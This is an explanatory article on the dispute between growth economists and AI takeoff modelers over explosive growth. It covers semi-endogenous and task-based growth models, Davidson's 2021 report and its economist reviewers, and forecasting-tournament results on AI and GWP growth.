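# Debates between growth economists and AI takeoff modelers over explosive growth

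## The two groups and the growth theory they share

The debate over explosive growth is about how much advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could speed up the economy. Some researchers think that machines able to do nearly all human work could raise growth about tenfold. Most growth economists expect AI to add between a few tenths of a percentage point and a few percentage points to annual growth. Both groups start from the same historical record. Average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1880, and Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the rate.

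Growth economists are academics who study what determines long-run output and productivity. They include Charles (Chad) Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford, Benjamin Jones of Northwestern, Philippe Aghion of the Collège de France and Daron Acemoglu of MIT. Takeoff modelers study how AI could speed up its own progress and, as a result, economic growth. Many have worked at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), or at the research organization Forethought. Tom Davidson wrote Open Philanthropy's 2021 report on explosive growth. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho wrote about it at Epoch AI.

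A few people work with both groups. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, and Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, wrote a review of growth models with advanced AI, and both reviewed a draft of Davidson's report. Trammell also discussed the economics of AI with Ho on Epoch AI's podcast, Epoch After Hours. He found errors in a well-known chapter by Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Chad Jones, who thank him for it. Both Joneses also commented on Davidson's report. So the disagreement has persisted among people who know each other's models fairly well.

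The disagreement is large. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI professionals, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments). The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. When asked to suppose that AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist raised the forecast for the late 2040s to 3.5%, and the median AI professional raised it to 5.3%. Even the AI professionals, who work at AI companies and policy institutes, forecast far less growth than takeoff modelers consider possible. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, judged growth above 30% a year by 2100 "plausible but far from certain". Erdil and Besiroglu (2023),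 in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, gave about even odds that widespread automation, followed by such growth, will happen this century.

### Rates, levels and what they measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year, and gross world product (GWP) is the same measure for the world. "Real" figures remove the effect of inflation. Total factor productivity (TFP), the usual measure of technological progress, is output per unit of capital and labor combined. It rises when the same machines and hours of work yield more. TFP grows more slowly than GDP, which also rises when there are more machines or workers. In Karger and colleagues' baseline figures, US GDP grew by about 2.4% a year over the five years to 2025 and TFP by about 1%.

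Small differences in a growth rate compound into very large differences in output. At a rate $g$, output doubles in $\ln 2/\ln(1+g)$ years:

| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 |
| 3.5% | 20 | 1.4 |
| 15% | 5 | 4.0 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |

A rise in the *level* of output differs from a rise in its growth rate. Suppose a new technology gives the economy a one-time boost of 19%, spread over ten years. Annual growth is about 1.75 percentage points higher during that decade and then returns to its old rate, though the economy stays 19% larger than it would have been. The two are easy to confuse because forecasts come in both forms. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, describe the debate as running from Acemoglu's estimate of under 2% of extra US GDP over ten years to growth in gross world product above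 30% a year. Acemoglu's figure is a ten-year total, equivalent to less than 0.2 percentage points of growth a year, while the 30% is an annual rate. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) converts a set of forecasts to yearly additions to growth and gets a range from 0.1% to 30%, although some of the forecasts are for the world and others are for a single country.

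### Ideas, people and machines

For all that distance, the two groups use much the same theory. It begins with a production function, a formula for how much output an economy gets from its inputs. A common version is

$$Y = A\,K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$$

where $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital (machines, buildings, computers), $L$ is labor and $A$ is TFP. Erdil and Besiroglu give labor an exponent of 0.7, which leaves 0.3 for capital. With those values, doubling the number of machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by only 23%, and each further doubling brings another 23%. More and more machines share the same number of workers. An economy therefore cannot keep growing just by saving and investing.

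Doubling both machines and workers doubles output, since one could in principle build and staff a copy of every factory. No one has to invent the factory's technology again, because everyone can use an idea at once. The theory depends on this property of ideas. Davidson gives the example of a solar panel design, which one factory can use without depriving another of it, whereas a worker or machine can only be in one place at a time. If machines and workers double and technology also improves, output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

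New ideas have to come from somewhere, and in most of these models they come from research effort. Semi-endogenous growth theory, which goes back to work by Chad Jones in 1995, adds that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. In the notation of Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, technology grows at the rate

$$g_A \propto A^{-\beta}L^{\lambda}$$

Here $L$ stands for the supply of researchers. The parameter $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and $\lambda$ measures how much is lost to crowding when more researchers work in parallel. For $g_A$ to stay constant, growth in the number of researchers has to offset the rising difficulty exactly, which gives

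$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_L$$

Technology grows in proportion to growth in the research workforce. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about one third for the constant of proportionality, $\lambda/\beta$, in the US economy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* quotes research finding that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. Doubling in 13 years is growth of about 5.5% a year, and one third of that is 1.8%, close to the 2% in the historical record.

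A country can raise its research effort for a while by moving a larger share of its people into research, but that share cannot rise indefinitely. In the long run, the number of researchers grows only as fast as the population, so population growth limits economic growth. Davidson concludes that because population growth is slowing, growth in income per person should slow too, unless there is some new source of research effort. This conclusion is often overlooked in arguments about explosive growth.

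Population is a persistent limit on growth because more output does not lead to more people the way it leads to more machines. Davidson calls an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable because a richer economy builds more machines. If a share $s$ of output is invested and a fraction $\delta$ of machines wears out each year, the capital stock changes by $sY-\delta K$. Labor was probably accumulable for most of history, when more food meant more surviving children. That stopped around 1880 in the richest countries, where families had fewer children as incomes rose. Since then, more output has led to more machines and ideas but not more workers.

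If AI lets machines do what workers and researchers do, an economy can increase its supply of labor by investing in machines. The models of both groups then allow growth to accelerate, under conditions that economists began to work out in earnest in the late 2010s. For Trammell and Korinek, the central question is therefore whether and when AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth on its own.

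Not everyone accepts the semi-endogenous account. Davidson put the probability that it explains recent growth at about 75%. Trammell and Korinek review rival models in which something other than a shortage of researchers holds back technology. In some, experiments have to happen one after another, while in others a faster stream of inventions shortens the time for which each inventor can profit, so firms invest less in research. If forces like these are strong enough, automating research need not produce explosive growth. But Chad Jones and the takeoff modelers have mostly argued over the semi-endogenous version, so their dispute is narrower than the forecasts suggest.

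### Tasks and weak links

The formula for output treats labor as a single quantity, but AI replaces people in some activities before others. A task-based model accounts for this by building output from many tasks, each done by workers or by machines. Automating a task means switching it from workers to machines. In their 2019 chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones applied such models to AI, building on earlier work by Joseph Zeira and by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo.

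Results in these models depend heavily on one number, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, written $\sigma$. It measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Take the simplest case, two equally weighted tasks with outputs $X_1$ and $X_2$:

$$Y=\left(\tfrac12 X_1^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+\tfrac12 X_2^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

If $\sigma=0.5$, this simplifies to $Y=2X_1X_2/(X_1+X_2)$. Start with one unit of each task, so that $Y=1$. Now let AI expand the first task while the second stays at one unit. Ten units of the first task give $20/11$, or 1.82. A hundred give 1.98. However large $X_1$ becomes, output never gets past 2. If instead $\sigma=1$, the formula becomes $Y=\sqrt{X_1X_2}$, and output has no ceiling:

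| Output of task 1 (task 2 fixed at 1) | $\sigma=0.2$ | $\sigma=0.5$ | $\sigma=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.19 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 1.19 | 1.98 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 1.19 | 2 | No ceiling |

When the elasticity is below 1, the scarce task limits total output. Growth economists call such tasks weak links, or bottlenecks. The related term "Baumol effects" comes from the economist William Baumol, who observed that sectors with fast productivity growth tend to become a smaller share of the economy and slow ones a larger share. Jones notes, for example, that a phone has over 100 million times as many transistors as a computer from the early 1970s, yet information technology's share of US output is still only a few percent, because its price fell about as fast as its quantity rose.

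Jones has used the same reasoning to estimate how much AI could raise output. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, and in the model he built with Tonetti an unlimited supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a more drastic calculation from a journal article by Jones. In it, AI replaces all cognitive labor, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. In the two-task formula, a gain of that size corresponds to an elasticity of 0.2; at 0.5 the gain would be 100%. Both figures are ceilings on a one-time rise in the level of output. The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity, and nobody can estimate the elasticity for an economy full of AI directly from past data.

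The example leaves out that when machines take over a task, the people who did it can move to the tasks that remain. If half the workers were on each task and those on the first all move to the second, $X_2$ doubles, and at $\sigma=0.5$ the ceiling rises from 2 to 4. Repeated over many tasks, this can sustain growth. Aghion and colleagues show that if machines take over a constant fraction of the *remaining* tasks each year, output can grow at a steady rate indefinitely, much as it has over the past 150 years. In their example, labor still earns about two thirds of income.

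A low elasticity here means that tasks are hard to substitute for each other, not that machines are poor substitutes for people. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) assumes that machines and workers substitute perfectly within any one task. Weak links therefore restrain growth for as long as some task still needs slowly improving humans. Jones and Tonetti agree that growth can explode once machines can do every task, so how long the last tasks still need people matters at least as much as the elasticity. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the divergence between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each group takes these bottlenecks. That makes weak links a likely crux, a disputed point on which a change of mind would change the conclusion.

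### Three thresholds for explosive growth

Explosive growth means, roughly, growth at ten times today's rate. Exact definitions differ, and a probability estimated for one definition is of little use for judging the others.

Davidson's threshold for explosive growth is GWP growth of more than 30% in a year. Erdil and Besiroglu also use 30%, but measure it from the highest GWP of any previous year. A bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, reprinted in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, uses the same measure and runs to the start of 2043. A similar jump in world energy use would also settle it. Some forecasting studies use a threshold of 15% GWP growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, a wager from August 2026, requires US real GDP per person to reach at least 15% above its earlier peak in some quarter up to the end of 2033.

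The choice between a world total and a national figure matters most. Suppose the United States produces a quarter of world output and grows by 15% while everyone else grows by 3%. GWP then grows by only 6%, so the United States could meet the American threshold in a year when world growth was far below both global thresholds. A boom concentrated in Asia could push world growth past a global threshold while American growth stayed below its own. Population growth makes a smaller difference. GWP is the number of people times average income, as Open Philanthropy explains in a plain-language companion to Davidson's report, so if the population grows by 1%, a 15% rise in GWP is a rise of just under 14% per person.

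The starting point can also matter, because an economy that shrinks by a fifth and then recovers grows by 25% in the recovery, though it is no larger than before the slump. Measuring growth from the previous peak excludes such recoveries, which a plain annual growth rate would count. The deadlines also vary, from 2033 to 2100, so someone could think explosive growth is more likely than not this century and still bet against it happening in the next seven years.

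## 2017 to 2021: growth models that allow explosion, and the first report's reviewers

The formal case for explosive growth came from growth economists. Aghion and colleagues first circulated their chapter in 2017, four years before Davidson's report. They worked out when AI would make growth run away, as well as cases where growth stays steady. They distinguish two outcomes that futurists often both call a "singularity": the growth rate rises without limit while output stays finite at every date, or output becomes infinite at a finite date. The second cannot literally happen, but it shows that the feedback in the equations is very strong.

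### When machines do all the work

The simplest case needs only the production function $Y=AK^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$ and a saving rate $s$. If machines never wear out, the capital stock grows each year by $sY$. Dividing by $K$ gives its growth rate:

$$g_K=\frac{sY}{K}=sA\left(\frac{L}{K}\right)^{1-\alpha}$$

As machines pile up, $L/K$ shrinks and growth from investment fades. Now let machines do every task. The exponent $\alpha$ becomes 1, labor drops out, and

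$$Y=AK,\qquad g_K=sA,\qquad g_Y=g_A+sA$$

Nothing slows growth any more. The economy would grow at the constant rate $sA$ if technology $A$ were constant, so if $A$ keeps rising, the growth rate also rises, with no upper limit.

How fast this happens depends on the numbers. Suppose people save 25% of output, machines yield a third of their own value in output each year, and $A$ improves by a steady 2% a year:

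| Years after full automation | Growth of capital ($sA$) | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 10% |
| 20 | 12% | 14% |
| 40 | 18% | 20% |
| 60 | 27% | 29% |

Growth jumps to 10% immediately but takes about 60 years to reach 30%, and accounting for depreciation would slow it further. So full automation of goods production accelerates growth, but growth reaches 30% within a few years only if technological progress also speeds up.

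### When machines do the research

Technology would speed up if machines did the research too. In a stripped-down version, Aghion and colleagues let each advance feed directly into the next, so that $\dot A=A^{1+\phi}$, where $\dot A$ is the yearly change in technology. The solution is

$$A(t)=\left(A_0^{-\phi}-\phi t\right)^{-1/\phi}$$

If $\phi$ is positive, the bracket reaches zero at time $1/(\phi A_0^{\phi})$ and technology becomes infinite. If $\phi$ is zero, technology grows at a constant rate, and if $\phi$ is negative, growth slows. The sign of $\phi$ depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, and the authors concede that much of the evidence suggests $\phi$ is low.

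People need not drop out of every task for growth to explode. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, machines do a share $\alpha$ of the tasks in goods production and a share $\kappa$ of those in research, and $\eta$ measures how strongly ideas raise output. As before, $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Output then becomes infinite at a finite date if

$$\frac{\eta\,\kappa}{(1-\alpha)\,\beta}>1$$

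With $\alpha$, $\kappa$ and $\beta$ all equal to one half, the condition holds whenever $\eta$ exceeds one half. If ideas are much harder to find, with $\beta=3$ and $\eta=1$, machines have to do more than three quarters of the tasks in both goods production and research. But as $\alpha$ approaches 1, the left side grows without limit, so enough automation always outweighs the rising difficulty of research. One of the errors Trammell found was in the last step of the published proof, but the result still holds. Chad Jones's annotated copy points to Trammell's correct version and to another by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

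If the elasticity is below 1, which the authors consider the natural case, growth explodes only if machines can do every task. Automating a fixed share of research raises the level of technology once but doesn't change its long-run growth rate. Automating a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks every year raises long-run growth, but growth stays steady. It also stays steady when the automated tasks are in goods production.

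Full automation does not guarantee an explosion either. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing for ideas in a pond, where AI may be better at catching ideas but cannot add more. Natural laws may also limit some essential activities. Computers have become about $10^{11}$ times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have gained only modestly in efficiency and thermodynamics leaves them little room for more. If an activity like power generation is essential, output depends on it, so even a superintelligent AI would have to find ways to improve physical work as well as thought. Incentives matter too, because if research still needs some human input and each invention displaces the last one almost immediately, nobody earns enough from inventing to make it worthwhile.

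### Davidson's question and his answer

Open Philanthropy came to the subject through AI forecasting. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, had defined transformative AI as AI that drives GWP growth to about 20–30% a year, and put the chance of it by 2100 at about 80%. Davidson asked whether there was any strong economic reason to reject such forecasts, using 30% annual growth as his threshold for explosive growth.

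He began by contrasting two growth records. Incomes in the richest countries have grown at a constant rate for 150 years, but world growth has accelerated over the past 10,000 years. It took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. David Roodman, also at Open Philanthropy, had fitted a curve to the long record in which each doubling of gross world product raises the growth rate by about 46%. When extrapolated, the curve gives a median date of 2043 for the first year of growth above 30%.

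Davidson doubted that date because the same curve gives growth of about 7% for 2020, roughly twice the actual average of the preceding two decades. His variant, which starts from actual recent growth, delays the explosion by about 40 years. More important, extrapolating the curve means assuming that more output still leads to more labor. He therefore concluded from the long record only that growth accelerated while more output led to more people, and that it could accelerate again if more output led to more AI workers.

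The evidence for the first part of that claim is disputed. Davidson cites the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that had no contact with one another for thousands of years. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, as one would expect if more people produce more ideas. An exact match would occur by chance only once in 120 times, but the regions differed in much besides population. Ancient output figures are very uncertain, and most papers on long-run growth describe a single jump around the industrial revolution instead of a gradual acceleration. Ben Garfinkel, another of the report's reviewers, analyzed the early data at greater length than Davidson had and disagreed with him about whether growth was accelerating before the industrial revolution.

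The part about AI relies less on ancient history. Davidson added workers who can be built like machines to a range of standard models and found that most of the models then produce explosive growth with plausible parameters. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a summary for general readers, Davidson (2021) explains that the AI would have to be able to replace people in most jobs, including scientific research, starting businesses, and running and upgrading factories.

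The report gives two probabilities. Its conclusion assigns more than 10% to explosive growth this century, from a chance above 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time and a chance above one third that growth then explodes. That is a floor. In an appendix Davidson gives a best guess of about 30% for a period of more than ten years in which GWP per person grows by over 30% a year. He put the chance of AI able to do any remote job by 2080 at 45%, the chance that such AI tends to produce explosive growth at 80%, and the chance that no unforeseen bottleneck stops it at 75%:

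$$0.45\times0.80\times0.75=0.27$$

A small allowance for explosive growth without such AI brings the total to nearly 30%. Davidson warned that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%. He also thought it more likely, at about 40%, that growth in income per person would stay below 1.5% a year for the rest of the century.

He dismissed three of the objections he considered. The first was that 30% growth is far outside experience, but he noted that 3% growth once was too. The second was that infinite output is absurd. He agreed, but thought a model can be useful up to the point where it breaks down. The third was that research has diminishing returns. His models already include these, and in them the growth in AI workers outweighs the effect.

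Davidson took other objections more seriously. One was that if an explosion were close, some large sector should already be growing very fast. The economist William Nordhaus had run seven tests for early signs in American data. Five found no movement toward an explosion, and the other two found movement so slow that the explosion would arrive around 2100. Davidson lowered his probability of an explosion before 2040 but hardly changed it for the second half of the century. He also accepted that a few tasks resistant to automation could hold back growth, as could regulation, slow experiments or scarce materials. He replied that people would have enormous incentives to remove these bottlenecks and that a single country doing so might be enough. He admitted that he had spent very little time on this question, although the 75% in his calculation depends on it.

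### The economists reply

Davidson published eight reviews with the report. Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 chapter with two others, liked its treatment of feedback loops but thought 30% growth very unlikely, without giving a number. He first objected to Davidson's argument that since growth once rose tenfold, it might do so again. Jones said the ratio depends heavily on an ancient growth rate that nobody knows. If that rate was 0.03%, growth has already risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300% a year look possible. He argued that the historical record does show that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson agreed that the ratio was sensitive to the ancient rate and said he would rely on it less, but he replied that an economist using Jones's method in 1600 would have ruled out the growth that followed.

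Jones also asked what 30% annual growth would look like. After 25 years people would be about 1,000 times richer by his rounded figures (exact compounding gives about 700), whereas Americans today have about 100 times the income needed to survive. Whole systems, such as airports and aircraft, would have to be replaced by something better within a few years, and their owners and workers would resist. Davidson suggested an easier route to such growth. If everyone in the world came to consume what people with $1 million a year consume now, average income would rise a hundredfold, which takes 18 years at 30% and needs few new inventions. Jones answered that this is a different subject. Poor countries are often poor because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and the growth models don't cover how AI would fix those problems. Davidson thought AI could at least make up for a shortage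 of skills.

They disagreed most sharply about bottlenecks. Jones pointed out that adding machines may not improve even a fully automated task much. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but doubling the number of them in a city does not get anyone across town faster. Somebody has to invent a faster way to travel, and that takes experiments. If an AI needs a larger particle collider to choose between its theories, it will have to wait until one is built.

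Jones then calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson did the same calculation and found that output would quadruple. Both calculations were correct, but they assumed different elasticities. In the two-task formula from the previous section, Jones's 50% increase corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.37, while Davidson used two thirds. Each described his value as usual or standard. An economy growing at 30% a year would reach Jones's gain in about a year and a half and Davidson's in a little over five years. For explosive growth to last, Davidson therefore needed AI to move on to further tasks, such as medical research or designing robots, before the gains from the first ones ran out.

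Jones and Davidson did come closer on how long such growth could last. Jones found a decade of 30% growth more plausible than a century of it, and Davidson agreed that longer spells were less likely. The event in Davidson's appendix is a spell of just over ten years, so Jones's concession about shorter spells brought Jones nearer to Davidson's claim.

### Would people want the output?

Another reviewer accepted much more of the theory but still put the chance of explosive GWP growth at practically zero, even if AI could replace people in every task. The review is unsigned, but Davidson attributes it to Dietrich Vollrath, an economist at the University of Houston. On the same assumption about AI, Vollrath gave explosive growth in *productivity* about a 20% chance and thought AI researchers were the best argument for it, but he doubted that explosive growth in output would follow.

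One reason is that people might choose more leisure. If productivity grew by 30% a year and only a third of that reached wages, real pay would double about every seven years. Someone who started work at 21 would earn four times as much by 35, and might well retire or work every other year. Hours have already fallen as countries have grown richer, so this would continue an existing trend. If people cut back on work and saving fast enough, GWP might not rise at all.

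Davidson replied that if robots make the goods, people can stop working without any loss of output. Vollrath accepted the logic but said that people might then choose to own fewer robots, since a family can use only so many servants. Human hours do not appear in the equation $g_K=sA$, so once automation is complete, a preference for leisure can slow growth only by lowering the saving rate $s$. The objection is therefore weaker against a fully automated economy than against a partly automated one, because the capital stock keeps growing as long as some owners or governments keep investing, even if others stop.

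Vollrath's other reason was demand, which creates a Baumol effect. When refrigerators become very cheap to make, people do not buy a dozen; they spend the savings on holidays or surgery, where productivity grows slowly. Vollrath conceded to Davidson that billions of poor people could absorb a great deal of output before demand became a limit, perhaps for a hundred years, though at 30% growth the limit would come much sooner. He also agreed that people may never have enough health, so they might go on building AI systems to do medical research. He was unsure how much the Baumol effect would hold back productivity, which might level off at twice today's level or at a thousand times.

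Vollrath also complained that the report seemed to treat explosive growth as the default. He noted that his daughter tripled in weight in her first year and at that rate would have weighed 2.7 billion pounds at 18. Davidson had meant to present two trends side by side, and he edited the abstract to make that clearer.

Paul Gaggl of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte was the most favorable of the economists. He found models in the style of Chad Jones the most plausible account of past growth and saw no reason to rule out 30% annual growth if AI could take over the search for ideas. He was less sure how long it could last. He took $4 billion a year, roughly what Bill Gates's fortune had grown by in a recent year, as a ceiling on what one person could consume. He calculated that average world income would reach that level in 46 years at 30% growth and in at least 600 years at 2%.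 He asked what further growth would be for after that. Davidson answered that better technology could keep raising the value of what people consume. Gaggl agreed that it might, but thought that by then innovation could make people happier without adding to measured output.

Anton Korinek questioned whether GWP is the right measure. It counts what people consume and invest in, which means that much of what AI systems use for themselves, such as electricity, counts only as an input. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, Korinek imagines two islands, one of AIs and one of humans. The AI island doubles its technology every year and sells marvelous services to the human island, but those services are a small part of what the humans buy, and the AIs' demand for energy drives up its price. Human GDP grows modestly while the AI economy explodes. Korinek called this one of his central scenarios. If he is right,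 a GWP forecast could be accurate and still miss the explosion in the AI economy.

Korinek had read an earlier draft, and his review changed the text more visibly than the others. Davidson had written mainly about whether labor would become accumulable. Korinek suggested asking more generally whether there are increasing returns to all the inputs an economy can accumulate, and Davidson rewrote the argument in those terms. Davidson also made it clearer that every existing growth model may leave out something important. The point about human GDP had less effect on the published question, which is still about GWP, although Davidson told Jones he wanted to separate human output from AI output in future work. In these exchanges, none of the four economists persuaded Davidson to give a different probability, and none gave a revised one of their own. He kept working with growth economists and published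 a paper with several of them in 2026.

### A map of the models

In their survey, Trammell and Korinek take no side in these exchanges. They sort models by where AI enters the economy. In the first group, AI helps to produce goods, either because capital becomes a better substitute for labor in general or because machines take over particular tasks. In the second, AI helps to produce ideas. They then examine how each change affects growth in output per person and the share of income that goes to workers, both of which have been fairly stable in industrialized countries. AI can change one without the other. For instance, most income might go to capital while growth barely changes, or growth might rise while workers keep their share.

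This division helps sort the disputes over Davidson's report. Benjamin Jones's example of self-driving cars concerns the production of goods, while his example of a particle collider concerns the production of ideas, so a reply to one does not answer the other. Vollrath's and Gaggl's doubts about what people would want fall mostly outside both categories, because the models usually assume that people keep saving and buying as output grows.

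The survey has changed mainly in its intended readers. An early version was partly for people with technical training outside economics. It explained terms such as the elasticity of substitution as they came up and explored some scenarios at greater length. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued a version for economists in October 2023. On the first page of the September 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek still direct other readers to the early version.

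Trammell and Korinek set out which assumptions lead to which kinds of growth, but they do not estimate how likely the assumptions are to hold, or when. Davidson had tried to do that for his own scenario, and Epoch AI tried again in its 2023 review of the arguments.

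## 2022 to 2024: forecasters rewarded for persuading each other

Davidson and his reviewers traded written comments on a report he had already drafted. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where people had months to argue and could win prizes for arguing well. The tournament was mainly about threats to humanity's survival, such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI, but one question was about explosive growth.

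The tournament ran from June to October and drew 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to a summary that Bridget Williams wrote with the Institute. Only some of the experts worked on AI, since others came from fields such as nuclear and biological risk. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The Institute later merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the merged teams debated and forecast again. They also wrote up the strongest case for their median forecast and the cases for higher and lower ones. Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, notes in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. There were 59 questions, so that left perhaps an hour for each.

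Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to reward it. For distant questions, the Institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for accurately predicting what other forecasters will say. To do this well, people should have to study the other side's best arguments. But someone can predict the other side's answer perfectly and still think it wrong, so the method rewards understanding more directly than agreement. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, which sets out the method, makes the modest case that better judgments would be worth having even if they improved only for events one to five years ahead.

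### The growth question

The Institute asked whether, by 2100, world GDP in any year would exceed 115% of its highest level in any earlier full year. In Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), Clancy reports that the superforecasters' median fell from 5% to 2.5% during the tournament, while the AI experts' median stayed at 25%. He describes the final gap as twelvefold, but these medians differ by a factor of ten. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar gives the Institute's final superforecaster median as 2.75%, which reduces the factor to about nine. Clancy also describes all 80 experts as AI experts, but the 25% that Hadshar reports is the median of only five people. The median across all types of expert was 19%.

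After the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023, the Institute asked participants the same question again, without rewards or discussion. Many more of the AI experts answered this time:

| Chance of world growth above 15% in some year by 2100 | End of tournament | Later survey |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% | 3% (78 people) |
| All experts | 19% | 10% (58 people) |
| AI experts | 25% (5 people) | 5% (23 people) |

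In the later survey, the AI experts' median for explosive growth by 2100 was barely above the superforecasters'. Participants were also asked about "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as the same 15% jump in world GDP. Both groups rated this more likely by 2070 than by 2100, which is inconsistent because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The AI experts gave 15% for 2070, while the superforecasters gave 3.8% for 2070 and 3% for 2100. AI experts did think explosive growth more likely than superforecasters did, but their medians were anywhere from less than twice as high to nine times as high, and the larger figure depends on five people.

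The superforecasters moved away from the experts during the tournament, though some of that may have happened while they were still talking only to each other. They also came to agree more with each other. The spread of their median estimates for when an AI system would pass a set of demanding tests shrank by 38%, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%.

### Human-level AI without explosive growth

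The later survey also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly as that would. Setting those answers beside the growth answers for the same year helps to locate the disagreement:

| Median forecast | AGI by 2070 | Growth above 15% by 2070 | Growth forecast as a share of AGI forecast |
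|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 13% | 3.8% | 29% |
| All experts | 25% | 16% | 64% |
| AI experts | 20% | 15% | 75% |

The last column is only a rough guide to how likely each group thought explosive growth would be *if* AGI arrived. Dividing one median by another does not give the median person's view, and explosive growth could also occur without AGI. Still, the superforecasters and the AI experts were fairly close on AGI and much further apart on its economic effects. The superforecasters' position resembles that of the growth economists who reviewed Davidson's report. Davidson had put the chance of explosive growth at about 60% once AI could do any remote job, and he had set a higher threshold for explosive growth.

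The same pattern is starker in the tournament's own forecasts. Superforecasters gave a 75% chance that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on advanced AI, would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists, but less than a 3% chance of explosive growth by then. AI experts gave 87% and 25%, so even they thought AGI would probably come without explosive growth.

Hadshar also collected the arguments that teams wrote down, mostly about when advanced AI would arrive. People who expected it soon pointed to recent progress in language models. Others cited about 75 years of predictions that had proved too optimistic. One forecaster thought AI would surpass people in many areas long before it became general, because the last 5% of the problem would be much harder than the first 95%. This resembles the economists' argument about weak links, but it doesn't include an elasticity that anyone could try to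 estimate.

The Institute also put some of the participants' forecasts into Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which uses trends in algorithms and spending to estimate when developers will be able to train transformative AI. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the model gives a 76% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with Epoch's own inputs. It gives 53% with inputs from the superforecasters, who expected much slower progress in algorithms and much slower growth in spending. Yet when the Institute asked the superforecasters directly, they put the chance at 3.8%. Part of that difference comes from definitions, since the model estimates when an AI capability will arrive and the survey question was about GDP. The Institute also thought that participants would probably reject the model's assumptions. If so, takeoff modelers could not have persuaded the superforecasters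 by correcting their inputs.

The weight the superforecasters' views deserve depends partly on their record, which is mostly on short-term questions about politics and economics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares the two groups on the 38 tournament questions that had known answers by 2025. On questions about AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and AI experts 24.6%. For an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. This counts against the superforecasters' growth forecasts to the extent that they relied on slow AI progress, but their answers on AGI suggest that they doubted the economic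 effects of AI even more than they doubted rapid progress.

### The follow-up on AI risk

The forecasters may have failed to agree because they had too many questions to think hard about any one of them. The Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The project was about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, rather than about growth. The tournament had also revealed a wide gap on that question. In a separate post on AI risk, Hadshar reports that AI experts gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.38%.

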